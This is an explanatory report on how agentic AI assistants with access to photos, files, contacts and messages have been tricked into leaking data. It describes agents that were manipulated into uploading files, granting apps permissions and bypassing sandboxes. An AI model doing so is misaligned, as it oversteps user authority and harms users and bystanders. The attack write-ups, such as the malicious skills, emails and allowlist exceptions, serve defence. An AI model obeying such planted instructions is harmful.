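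OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers. It acknowledged the problem on 3 September, and Radware published its findings on the 18th. Radware sells network security and used the article to recruit testers for a product that protects AI agents. It tested only Gmail but states that the same pattern extends to other connectors, including Google Drive, Dropbox, Outlook and Microsoft Teams. The claim is plausible because those connectors also bring in text that strangers can write, but ShadowLeak did not demonstrate the theft of files from Dropbox.

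The "Memory Heist" of July 2026 stole even less text, taking it from what Claude's ordinary chat app remembers of past conversations, which people seldom think of as stored data. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a website that got Claude to disclose the user's name, home city and employer. The user only had to have Claude open the site.

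Anthropic allowed Claude to open only certain web addresses, so that it could not make up a new one with private data inside. Willison tested this protection in September 2025, admired it, and concluded that the tool could not be used for exfiltration. Ten months later, Ayush Paul used it for exfiltration through an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. Anthropic has since removed the exception. It paid Paul no reward, saying that its own staff had already identified the problem.

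*The Read-Only Lie*, by the personal blogger dyb, describes how private data got out even though Claude's web tool could only read pages and could not fill in forms or post anything. Users could easily misread "read-only" on a settings page, because an assistant that can't change anything may still be able to reveal private data.

The theft of a name, a city and an employer is minor, and most people have all three on a public profile. But the memory they were taken from can hold much more. After the birthday errand, it might contain captions of the children's photos and the note about "Grandma". Withdrawing the assistant's permission to use the photo library does not delete them.

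The flaw in the Claude for Chrome browser extension needs the most attention from current users, because nobody has confirmed a fix. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company Manifold Security found that a different extension, if it can run on the claude.ai website, can start some of Claude's built-in tasks. These include tasks that read Gmail, the calendar, and the most recent Google Doc and its comments. The other extension cannot give Claude instructions of its own. Anthropic removed that ability in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed.

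By default, Claude then shows a box and waits for the user to approve the task. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs straight away. Manifold rates the problem 7.7 in the first situation and 9.6 in the second, on the standard ten-point scale for software flaws. Manifold demonstrated only the start of the task. The Hacker News does not describe mailbox contents reaching an outsider's server, so the case is weaker evidence of theft than ShadowLeak is.

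Anthropic's handling of the report is hard to follow. Manifold sent it on 21 May 2026. Anthropic replied the next day and closed it as a duplicate of the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June, it marked that earlier report as resolved. In July, eight versions after the one Manifold first examined, the code was unchanged. The Hacker News checked this independently by unpacking the current version. In September, *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) described ClaudeBleed as closed but did not discuss Manifold's findings. Users can only assume that the flaw is still there. The Hacker News advises them to switch off "Act without asking" and review every extension that can read or change data on claude.ai.

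Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts Manifold's work among four pieces of research on broken agents within about ten days that July. Another case involving the same product followed in August, when researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented PleaseFix, a family of flaws in five browsers with built-in agents. Borah writes that with Claude for Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox was enough to send out the user's Gmail, share their Google Drive, and take over their accounts on Slack, X and Claude. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, and describes the attack in two sentences without mentioning a fix. If the account is accurate, PleaseFix did more damage from one ordinary request than anything else in the table.

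The October report on Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, belongs with these cases because the attack also begins with an email. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, reports that researchers at Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security products, got around the agent's guardrails. Until Manus confirms which data was accessible and whether it has fixed the flaw, anyone who has linked a mailbox to it should treat the matter as unresolved.

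No demonstration in the table took an address book, but several involved contacts indirectly. A stolen mailbox contains the addresses of everyone who has written to it, and Nassi and colleagues foresaw a worm that would collect them. In Yair's attack through notifications, the attacker could make Gemini announce an invented message as coming from one of the user's real contacts, even though the attacker did not know that contact's name. The name never left the phone, but it was still useful to the attacker because people tend to do what a message from their manager asks. A list of data that might leak would not have covered this risk.

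### Whole files

For photos, the important attacks are those that steal complete files. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent for office work that can read nearly everything its user can read in their company's Microsoft 365 storage. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user adds a skill found online and asks Cowork what they worked on that week. Cowork sends the user a summary through Teams, Microsoft's chat program. When the user opens it, an attacker receives links that let anyone download the user's documents without signing in. The test documents held personal and financial data, and the attack worked in all five trials.

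According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message. PromptArmor found that Cowork does not ask when the recipient is the user. The user could not switch this exception off, and the record of Cowork's actions did not show the message's actual contents.

Cowork normally chooses between two of Anthropic's models. When PromptArmor repeated the test with the more capable one, Claude Opus 4.7, selected throughout, it searched more thoroughly for the week's documents and so handed over more of them. A smarter assistant may well be harder to fool, but it is not necessarily safer, because once fooled it is also better at finding things.

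PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products to companies, treats the case as a design risk because each part of the system did what Microsoft had built it to do. It reports no fix. Administrators can block downloads from the company's storage, but most offices would find this impractical because people could then open the affected files only in a browser and could not print or synchronise them.

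PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a second flaw in Cowork, this one a plain bug. The user again relies on a skill from the web, this time to compare two documents. Cowork runs programs in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The skill bypassed the sandbox, and the attacker could then fetch emails, files, chat history and data from connected services at will. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that the flaw had been fixed.

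An attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork appeared within two days of the product's release in January 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows the agent uploading the user's files to the attacker's account. Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations, but these included Anthropic's own service, which received the upload. Willison wrote that the agent could be made to upload "any files it can see". PromptArmor described the underlying weakness as known but unresolved.

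AgentFlayer, a set of attacks that Zenity presented in August 2025, is an earlier example of such attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn* (2025), a user who uploaded one malicious document to ChatGPT could trigger a search of their connected Google Drive for passwords and similar secrets. OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches, but some other vendors declined to change their products because they considered the behavior intended. A user who checks a vendor's notices for fixes will not find flaws that the vendor considers intended behavior.

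The newest case comes from Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on 4 November 2026, which examines Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude on their computer. A malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run programs on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same Claude account. An attacker who can run programs on a computer can usually open anything the user can, which on a home computer often includes family photos. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, though Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design. Weizman's company, Forever, sells protection against such attacks.

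### From documents to photo libraries

None of these demonstrations took a photo library or a collection of voice recordings. The closest are the Gemini panel in Chrome, which exposed files of every kind on the computer, and PleaseFix, which shared a Google Drive that may have contained pictures.

How much the document cases show about photos depends largely on where the photos are stored. They are strong evidence for photos in the same cloud folder as the documents, because download links and uploads work the same way for a photo as for a spreadsheet. Neither of the Cowork attacks that moved whole files depended on the files being text. Many people let their phones automatically copy every picture to a cloud drive, where a connector can open the pictures as files. They have reason to assume that an attack that takes documents from that drive could take the photos too.

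There is much less evidence of attacks on a photo library that requires its own permission. An assistant connected to Gmail cannot open the phone's gallery unless the user has also allowed that. No published test in the table starts with an assistant that has this permission and ends with someone else obtaining the pictures. The same is true of the voice memo app. Given what the same assistants did with documents, it would be surprising if photos and voice memos were immune, but this inference from similarity should carry less weight than five successful trials out of five.

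The size of the data also matters. ShadowLeak and the Memory Heist each moved a few words. A name and address fit into fewer than a hundred characters, while a phone photo usually takes up millions of bytes, so the theft of an address is little evidence that the same attack could steal a photo. The two cases are relevant to derived data, because a caption or a line from a transcript is as short as an address, and an assistant may keep it in the kind of place that the Memory Heist reached.

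Searching for photos could also differ from searching for documents. An assistant can find documents by the words in them, and Cowork could choose easily because it took the ones the user had worked on that week. Photos often have names like IMG_4127, so an assistant searching for particular ones would have to look at the images. This might slow down a thief who was after one picture, but it wouldn't hinder one who wanted the whole folder.

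### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers performed every attack described so far, and there is little evidence that criminals do the same. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing prompt injection tools aimed at AI agents. This suggests that they intend to use them, but it does not establish that they have stolen anyone's photos.

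None of these researchers, vendors or journalists reports a confirmed theft of photos or voice recordings through an agentic assistant. The closest case is the Meta employee's post about exposed iCloud photos, and nobody has suggested that a thief was responsible.

This absence is only moderately reassuring, because such a theft would be very hard to notice. ShadowLeak left no trace on the victim's screen or computer, and Copilot Cowork's activity record did not show the harmful part of the message. Borah points out that browser agents work inside accounts where the user has already signed in, so no strange login sets off an alarm. Someone who found their pictures for sale a year later would have little reason to suspect the assistant that had sorted them.

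Another, more comfortable explanation is that thieves have not needed assistants. The criminals in the FBI's August 2026 warning got intimate pictures by guessing passwords and similar methods. Others have used malicious phone apps. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky described SparkCat, malware inside apps on the official Google and Apple stores. The infected apps had been downloaded more than 242,000 times from Google's store alone. SparkCat requested access to the photo gallery, searched for pictures that contained text, and sent its operators those that seemed to show the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. Many people take a screenshot of that phrase when they set up a wallet, and anyone who has it can take the money.

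Four months later Kaspersky described SparkKitty, a related but less selective program. Some versions copied all the pictures in the gallery, probably also to find wallet recovery phrases. Both programs spread through apps that looked useful, and both relied on the user to tap "allow" when the app requested access to photos.

Neither attack used an AI assistant, so they are not evidence that criminals can steal photos through one. They are good evidence that criminals want photo galleries and can handle them in bulk, and that a sizeable number of people will grant gallery access to an app they hardly know. They also show that a stolen image can be valuable without being intimate or showing a face. For SparkCat's operators, the most valuable image on the phone was a screenshot of a dozen or so words, which its owner had probably forgotten.

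## Choosing permissions for photos, microphones, files and contacts

A user can't tell in advance which assistant the next attack will work on, but can limit the data an assistant is able to give away. Suppose the parent in the birthday errand has 20,000 photos. A successful theft can take all of them if the assistant may open the whole library, but at most 12 if the parent lets it open only 12 pictures from the party.

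The operating system enforces this cap and the language model has no part in the decision, so the cap holds however clever the attack is. It doesn't make an attack less likely. If one errand in a hundred lost every photo within reach, the average loss per errand would be 200 photos with access to the whole library and 0.12 with access to only the selection. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but the first loss would be about 1,700 times the second whatever the real rate is.

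The number of photos the assistant can access can grow gradually. A parent who adds a dozen every week and never removes the old ones will have shared 624 by the end of the year. The cap also covers only one route to the photos, so a connector to a cloud drive that holds copies would bypass it.

If the parent grants access to only 12 photos, the parent has to find them first, which was most of the task. The assistant can still pick the best ten and send them, but it can't find a good picture that the parent had forgotten. It also can't do jobs that need the whole library, such as finding every photo of the grandmother since 2019 or clearing out duplicates.

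A middle course is for the parent to copy all 200 party pictures into one folder, remove the photo of the rash, and give the assistant access to only that folder. This takes a few minutes, still lets the assistant choose among the pictures, and limits any theft to about 1% of the library. It is probably the best option for most tasks.

### The narrowest grant on each system

| Where | Narrowest grant that still does the errand | Broader grant to refuse |
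|---|---|---|
| iPhone photos | Pick 12 pictures in the system's photo picker, or allow limited access and select them | Full access to the library |
| iPhone contacts | Share only the grandmother's entry | The whole address book |
| Android photos | Pick 12 pictures in the photo picker, or allow selected photos only | All photos and videos |
| Android contacts | Pick her entry when the app offers that, or type her number into the request | The contacts permission |
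| Windows files | A separate Windows account that holds copies of the 12 pictures | The user's personal folders, including Pictures |
| Mac files | Choose the pictures in the app's "open file" window | Full Disk Access |
| Microphone and camera | None; type the request | Access that lasts until the user withdraws it |
| Cloud photos and drives | Only files the user picks, or a second account with one shared folder | Read access to everything |
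| Cloud address book | None; type her number into the request | Read access to all contacts |

Apple, Google and Microsoft had introduced the phone, Windows and cloud controls in this table by the end of 2025 but may have changed them since, so a user should check each row against the device's settings page before relying on it.

On a phone, a photo picker is a window that belongs to the operating system. When an app asks for a picture, the user taps one and the app receives only that file. Limited access suits an app that needs to use the same photos again later, but old selections pile up under this setting. Dan Moren (2026) points out in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* that, unlike on a Mac, even an iPhone app with every available permission can't access certain parts of the system.

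Android's accessibility permission can undo the choices above. Google created it for people who can't easily use a touchscreen, and it lets an app read the screen and tap buttons in other apps. An assistant with this permission can open the gallery and scroll through all the photos, regardless of its own photo permission. Notification access can similarly expose messages, as the reports about Muse and Signal showed. To keep the cap of 12, a user has to refuse both permissions, which means giving up an assistant that can operate other apps.

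**Windows.** An ordinary desktop program on Windows can usually open any file its user can, and the privacy switches for pictures mostly govern apps from Microsoft's store. Microsoft's own agent features are stricter. In the late 2025 preview, an agent ran under a separate account and had to ask before opening the user's Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user had to allow or refuse all six together, so an agent that needed one picture also got access to any tax returns in Documents. A user of a newer version should check whether it offers access to Pictures alone. On many computers, that folder still contains years of photos imported from a phone.

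A separate Windows account is clumsy but works with any assistant. The parent creates a standard account, copies the 12 pictures into it and runs the assistant there. Windows normally keeps a standard account out of other users' folders.

**Microphones and cameras.** The birthday errand needs neither a microphone nor a camera. A parent who prefers to speak can use the phone keyboard's dictation key, which gives the assistant text instead of audio that may include other people in the kitchen. If a task needs the microphone, Android users can allow access for one session only, and users of other systems can turn it off afterwards. The Zoom attack on Gemini showed that denying the assistant camera access is not quite enough, so the permissions of any app it can start are also worth checking.

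On work devices running iOS 27 or macOS 27, an employer can combine an app's requests for camera, microphone, location and several other permissions into one. According to Apple, a user who taps "Allow" accepts all the defaults and sees no further prompts, while "Not Now" brings back the separate prompts. For an assistant on a work phone, "Not Now" is the better choice.

**Connectors.** A connector's scope is what the account provider lets the assistant do. The assistant's developer chooses which scope to request, and the user can often only accept or refuse it. Google Drive, for example, has offered developers one scope that covers only the files a user opens with their app and another that covers the entire drive. In 2025, Google Photos stopped letting outside apps read whole libraries through its official interface and directed them to a picker, where the user selects which photos to share.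 Users can check the approval screen for the word "all", which suggests a broad scope. A read-only scope prevents the assistant from deleting photos, but an attacker who hijacks the assistant could still use it to steal them.

When the scope is too broad, the user can connect the assistant to a second account that holds less. The parent can open a free account, share one folder of party pictures with it, and save the grandmother as its only contact. The new mailbox also contains no messages from strangers, which removes one of Willison's three conditions, at least until strangers learn the address. The grandmother won't recognize the sender, so the parent may want to call her first.

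Some providers make this decision for the user. Ma cites Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, as saying that the bank won't let any agents into customer accounts.

### Files on a Mac

macOS decides app by app. In Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac*, the company explains how to set which apps may open files on the Desktop and in Documents and Downloads. The same protection covers network drives and removable disks, as Apple notes in its security guide, which matters to anyone who keeps old photos on an external drive. Photos, contacts, the camera and the microphone have permissions of their own.

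The narrowest way to give an app a file needs no permission. If the user picks the file in the app's "open" window, macOS treats that as proof of intent and lets the app have it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). The Mac developer Michael Tsai reports in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* that access given this way doesn't appear in the settings and can last until the user resets the Mac's permissions and restarts. This is still far better than granting broader access, but someone who later audits the settings won't see all the access the user has given.

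When an assistant runs as a text command, macOS usually applies the permissions of the app that started it. In most cases that is Terminal, the Mac's built-in app for typing commands. Many experienced users gave Terminal Full Disk Access long ago, and Moren lists it as one of three apps with that access on a MacBook Air. An assistant started from Terminal on such a Mac can read nearly the whole disk without asking for permission. Checking what it can read therefore means looking at Terminal's entry as well as the assistant's own.

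The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) says that granting Full Disk Access is usually the simplest remedy when an app can't reach a folder, but warns that the habit leaves many apps with access they don't need. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* lists mail, messages, hidden and recently deleted photos, and data from other user accounts on the same Mac among the things the permission covers. On a family computer, a parent who grants it can therefore expose the other parent's files. An app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export all this data without asking again.

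### The ChatGPT plugin and the Muse dispute

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's text messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists the three permissions the plugin needs. AppleScript lets it send commands to other apps, Accessibility lets it operate their windows, and Full Disk Access lets it open the protected file where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. Full Disk Access is much broader than the task requires. A user who grants it to find a text from her sister also lets ChatGPT read every photo on the Mac.

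OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, doesn't index them, and keeps the resulting conversations on the Mac by default. If the user stores a conversation in the cloud, any message text in it is stored there too, may remain until the user deletes it, and may be used for ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's limits are reasonable, but they are product design choices that macOS doesn't enforce, and they would help little if someone took control of the assistant.

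Security specialist Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, which sells mobile security, thought the word "a little too strong", because spyware takes data without permission and this feature is off until the user turns it on. He still saw a significant risk, because users of the plugin lose many of the benefits of encryption.

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., wrote that Meta's Muse had read and uploaded his Messages database without his permission. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, disputed this. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports Stone as saying that Muse can read messages only if it has Full Disk Access from macOS and the user has turned on a Messages connector inside Muse. Aten replied that he had explicitly declined the connector and later found it enabled.

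Two Mac developers tested the claim. Manton Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes trying to read the Messages database with code he added to his own app, which, like Muse, is not sandboxed. macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, and macOS displayed a request that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson tried to recreate the events in Aten's articles and concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

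These tests are good evidence about macOS, and they make it unlikely that Muse broke through Apple's protection. They are weaker evidence about Aten's Mac, because nobody can now establish which settings were on that day. Aten's second article seems to suggest that he turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read messages afterwards. Heer finds the account confusing, and notes that if this is what happened, it may point to a security flaw in macOS. Muse added to the confusion by claiming that it had read Aten's notifications, which Reece regards as a hallucination.

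Meta's denial and Aten's complaint could both be largely true. If Aten granted Full Disk Access for some other purpose and declined the connector, the only remaining barrier was a switch inside Muse, and Meta's software controls what that switch does. Refusing access in the Mac's settings therefore protects a user better than refusing it in the assistant's.

Another Muse problem that month was a further reason to limit the assistant's permissions. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*, Meta fixed a flaw that could have let malicious software already on a Mac take over the assistant and use any access the user had given it. Software without permission to open the user's photos could then have opened them if the assistant had that permission.

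### What Apple changed

Apple issued a notice to developers on 2 October 2026. *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* (Bell, 2026) reported it the same day. Apple said Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work, and complained that some developers were using it to expose people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without those people fully understanding this. It added that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable. Apple promised extra controls but gave no details. It named no company, though Heer and Moren both took the notice as a response to Aten's story.

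The details came on 16 November, with a test version of macOS 27.3. A user who gives an app Full Disk Access in that version meets a new sequence of screens, which Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, walks through:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access settings, clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk.
2. macOS offers "Choose Folders" as the default. A user who takes it can open a few folders and leave the rest closed.
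3. A user who wants the full permission clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead, and then a separate red "OK" for each kind of exposure. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, counts three of them and compares the process to initialling the paragraphs of a legal document.
4. Only then can the user turn the permission on, enter a password and confirm.

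Apple also split up the permission for controlling other apps. In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an app send email, edit contacts and photos, record the screen and operate any program (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Version 27.3 reserves "Accessibility" for tools such as screen readers and adds "System & App Protection Override" for automation, including AI agents. Here the user can choose which apps an assistant may control, for example Mail but not Messages, and set each to "Ask First" or "At Any Time". A blue sign appears in the menu bar while one app controls another.

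For the birthday errand, it is sensible to give the assistant access only to the party folder and Mail, with Mail set to "Ask First". "At Any Time" saves a click but removes the parent's chance to notice that something is wrong.

Apple is leaving permissions that users have already granted in force, so if someone gave ChatGPT Full Disk Access in August, it will keep that access after the update without the user going through the new screens. Tsai found that the Files & Folders settings permanently show a red stop sign next to any app with Full Disk Access, and *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) describes a list of such apps in the menu bar. To narrow an old permission, the user has to open Privacy & Security in System Settings, select the app under Full Disk Access, remove it with the minus button, add it again and choose folders. The assistant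 may then stop doing some of its jobs. macOS 27.3 was still a test version in mid-November, and earlier versions don't offer the folder choice, so people using them should remove the permission and open files individually.

### Utilities, Siri and too many warnings

Developers of ordinary Mac software had reason to worry about tighter limits on Full Disk Access. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026), the developer explains that all but one of his apps use the permission because key features would work badly or not at all without it. His spam filter needs the user's mail, not text messages or browsing history, but macOS gave him no way to ask for mail alone. The November version lets users choose folders, but an app still can't tell macOS which ones it needs or find out which ones it can access, so the developer has to write instructions and hope that users follow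 them.

People who build agents have a different complaint. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Peter Steinberger, who wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work without supervision, but got more. He uses a Mac with no private data on it, so the warnings protect nothing there. His objection is fair for a programmer with a spare computer, but it is a weak reason to reduce alerts on a Mac that holds family photos.

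People mostly replied that the change turned out to be mild. Apple is keeping Full Disk Access and will let makers of backup software apply to keep the old, simpler procedure. Dave Nanian, who makes the backup program SuperDuper, found that it still seemed to work. The writer John Gruber, who had feared that Apple would go too far, thought the new settings gave users more control. So the change seems likely to add minutes to the installation of established utilities and lead to some support requests from confused customers.

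The charge that Apple favours its own assistant is harder to answer. Viticci concedes that Siri has comparable access without going through the same screens or appearing in the list. Heer expects most people to prefer a built-in assistant that already has access to everything over an outside one that comes with red warnings. He doubts that Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but the effect on competitors would be the same either way.

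Viticci argues that the folder choice could help competitors such as Meta and OpenAI, because people who don't trust them with a whole Mac might trust them with one folder. That depends on the companies making their assistants work within such limits. Heer had not considered this point, but still thinks some kinds of data will remain out of reach without the full permission. Heer also notes that macOS 27 gives Siri and Apple Intelligence access to apps unless the user excludes them. A user who checks only the Full Disk Access list will therefore miss Siri, whose access to apps has to be checked separately.

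Warnings also become less effective with repetition. Heer gives the example of Unclack, a small program that mutes the microphone while the user types. It has to monitor the keyboard, so macOS will describe it in much the same terms as software that steals passwords, and a person who has clicked through that warning for Unclack may click through it for an assistant. Moren, by contrast, has learned from years of detailed prompts to refuse permissions by default and turn them on later if something breaks, though he admits he is far from an average user.

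Whichever button people click, they can't give an app read-only access to files or see a record of what it has opened. Tsai would like both features. Read-only access would not prevent theft, but a record would have quickly settled the Muse dispute.

### People who never agreed

The user can grant every permission described so far without anyone asking the other children's parents or the people who texted the user in the past ten years. Walsh made the same point about the ChatGPT plugin, saying that the people he writes to would never learn that a third party could read the conversation.

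The system has no practical way to ask the people in a user's photos for permission. A phone can identify its owner but not who may speak for a child in a photo, and prompting every person in 20,000 pictures would be absurd. Designers therefore treat control of the device as authority over everything on it, which worked tolerably well when only the owner looked at its contents.

Other people could expose someone's private messages long before AI assistants existed, by forwarding them or taking screenshots. Heer adds that iCloud backups by default include message histories in a form that Apple can decrypt, so a careful person's texts may already be in a careless friend's backup. An assistant reduces the effort involved, because it can search years of conversations for a name, an illness or an address in seconds, whereas a screenshot shares one exchange that somebody picked.

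Denying an assistant access to one's own messages gives limited protection, because other people in the same chat may allow it. Suppose a group chat has thirty parents, and each of the other 29 has a one in ten chance of having given an assistant access to their messages. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one has done so is about 95% (1 − 0.9²⁹). Even a parent who has never installed an assistant therefore has good reason to assume that one can read the chat.

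Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add details about friends and relatives to the memory of its Muse agent, and that these people have no way to opt out. Walsh (2026), a committed opponent, claims in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* that Muse builds profiles of people's relationships, including people who have never installed it. The lack of an opt-out for bystanders is not specific to Muse, since it applies to any assistant that can open someone else's photos or messages.

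Limiting what the assistant can access is the main way a user can protect these people. The twelve party photos show six children and perhaps a few adults, while a library of 20,000 may show hundreds of people, including some who have since fallen out with the user. The parent can also choose pictures of the birthday girl alone, or ask the other parents in the group chat before letting an assistant handle the rest. On a shared Mac, anyone planning to turn on Full Disk Access should first ask the other account holders.

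## Apps that get an agent to hand over data

Suppose the parent has followed all the advice on permissions, so a shopping app has no access to contacts or photos. The parent asks an assistant to find out in that app why the party plates are late. If the app's developer is dishonest, the app can still get the grandmother's phone number, because the assistant can open the address book and copy the number into the app.

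Every permission works as designed in this case. A phone's operating system grants access based on which app requests it. It keeps each app's files separate from other apps, and it would block the shopping app from reading the address book. But the assistant moves between apps on the user's authority, so its actions look the same as a user opening a contact and then typing a number into a form. Both actions are routine, and nothing in the system connects them or compares them with what the parent asked for.

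### The confused deputy

Computer security has called this the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, had permission to write in its system directory so that it could record which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could not write there, but they could tell the compiler where to save optional debugging notes. When one customer gave the name of the billing file, the system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the notes overwrote the billing data.

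A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, traces the damage to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler could write to some files on the customer's behalf and to others on the system's, and it used the system's authority for a customer's request. Someone had misled a trusted program into using its power for them, without breaking into it.

A phone assistant is in a similar position, but there are many more ways to mislead it because it takes requests in ordinary language. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer with no token for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. A phone's photo picker works roughly this way, since an app receives only the pictures the user taps. The picker offers much less protection when an assistant taps on the user's behalf.

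### The MobiBound study

In *Who Asked for My Data?*, published in November 2026, Wu, Peng and colleagues used a testing system they called MobiBound to measure how often apps can exploit this. The attacker in their tests is the developer of an app the user has installed. The developer controls only that app, not the assistant, the phone or the apps that hold the private data. The user only has to ask the assistant for something ordinary in the app, such as the status of a request. The app then asks the assistant for data that the task does not need.

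The researchers tested nine phone agents with five language models on an Android phone, an iPhone and a Huawei phone running HarmonyOS. They drew up 83 scenarios covering 11 categories of data: photos and videos, audio files, contacts, calendars, documents, location, health, body-sensor data, text messages, call logs, and the private contents of individual apps. Text messages and call logs appeared only in the Android tests. Each agent ran every scenario for the phones it supports, five times with each model, for a total of 14,650 trials.

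An attack counted as successful only if the app obtained the data that the researchers had planted. That happened in 13,835 trials, or 94.44%. The rate was similar on all three systems (94.0% on Android, 94.4% on the iPhone and 96.0% on HarmonyOS) and varied little between agents. It varied somewhat more between models, from 81.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 98.9% for DeepSeek V4, with the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba in between.

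Even the 815 failures are not very reassuring, because in 458 of them the agent got stuck or ran out of steps. It refused, cancelled or denied something in the other 357, about one trial in 41.

### Who ends up with what access

Wu and colleagues sort the attacks into three patterns, which differ in what the app has at the end.

| What the agent does | What the app gets | Access afterwards | Attacker's successes |
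|---|---|---|---|
| Retypes the data | Text that the agent could see | None | 3,661 of 3,850 (95.1%) |
| Shares it through a normal channel, such as the phone's share menu | A complete item, including details the agent may never have looked at | None | 4,338 of 4,625 (93.8%) |
| Grants the app a permission | Anything the permission covers | Until the permission ends | 5,836 of 6,175 (94.5%) |

The researchers also demonstrated each pattern on a widely used app. Retyping exposed the details of a payment in Alipay. Sharing leaked a Google Keep note containing travel dates, a home address and a friend's phone number. Once it had a permission, their app read the names and numbers of several people in Google Contacts.

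Lasting permission is the worst outcome for contacts and photo libraries. An agent can retype a phone number, but it can only describe a photo. Sharing gives the app actual photos, but only the ones the agent selects. With permission for the whole library, the app can copy all 20,000 of the parent's photos without any further help from the agent, and it can come back for new ones. A family that takes 40 photos a week would expose about 2,000 more within a year.

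Allowing an app to read the user's address book takes one tap and can expose everyone in it. The phone's settings list the permission under the app that received it, so someone who checks only the assistant's permissions would miss it. Withdrawing the permission stops the app from reading the address book again, but does not delete what it has already copied.

Agents often grant permissions that a task does not need, even when nobody is trying to trick them. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports how four models responded to permission pop-ups during ordinary tasks in five Android apps. In one example, a clock app asks for microphone access while the agent is setting an alarm. GPT-5 granted 25.6% of the unnecessary requests, and Gemini 3 Flash granted 69.2%.

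The app named on a permission pop-up could strongly affect whether agents granted the request. During a calendar task, agents granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it appeared to come from the calendar app, and never when the same request appeared to come from a music app. Strict instructions cut unneeded grants to 1.5% or less for every model, but they also made Gemini refuse about two thirds of the permissions its tasks needed. A user who answers permission pop-ups personally avoids this trade-off but has to stay near the phone.

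### Photos, audio and contacts

Attacks succeeded in all 11 categories of data, including photos, audio files and contacts. The closest figure for personal media is a 94.4% success rate in trials where the agent gave the app access to particular items instead of a whole category. The app got the planted data in 1,793 of these 1,900 trials. In the study, this kind of access exists only for photos and videos, audio files, documents and contacts.

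This is a serious problem for anyone relying on limited access. When a parent personally chooses 12 party pictures to share, the rest of the library is protected. When the agent operates the picker, the app still gets only the selected items, but it has influenced the selection, which could then contain photos of the passport and the rash instead of the cake.

The audio results cover stored files, which would include voice memos saved as files. The 11 categories did not include live microphones or cameras. The microphone pop-ups in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* suggest that a dishonest app could often get microphone permission too, although nobody in that study was trying to steal a recording.

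### Eight attempts at a defence

Wu and colleagues tested eight defences. They tested the first five below on one agent with all five models, in 415 trials each, and the last three on all nine agents with a single model, in 200 trials each. Without any defence, 94.2% of attacks succeeded in the first setup and 98.5% in the second.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| The user's request forbids new permissions and taking personal data from other apps | 50.1% |
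| The agent's standing instructions explain general privacy principles | 93.5% |
| Both of these together | 49.4% |
| A check that each action fits the user's task | 73.5% |
| A check that permissions and data transfers stay within the task | 65.8% |
| The app holding the data blocks screen capture | 54.0% |
| The app holding the data hides its text from accessibility tools | 98.5% |
| Both kinds of hiding together | 54.0% |

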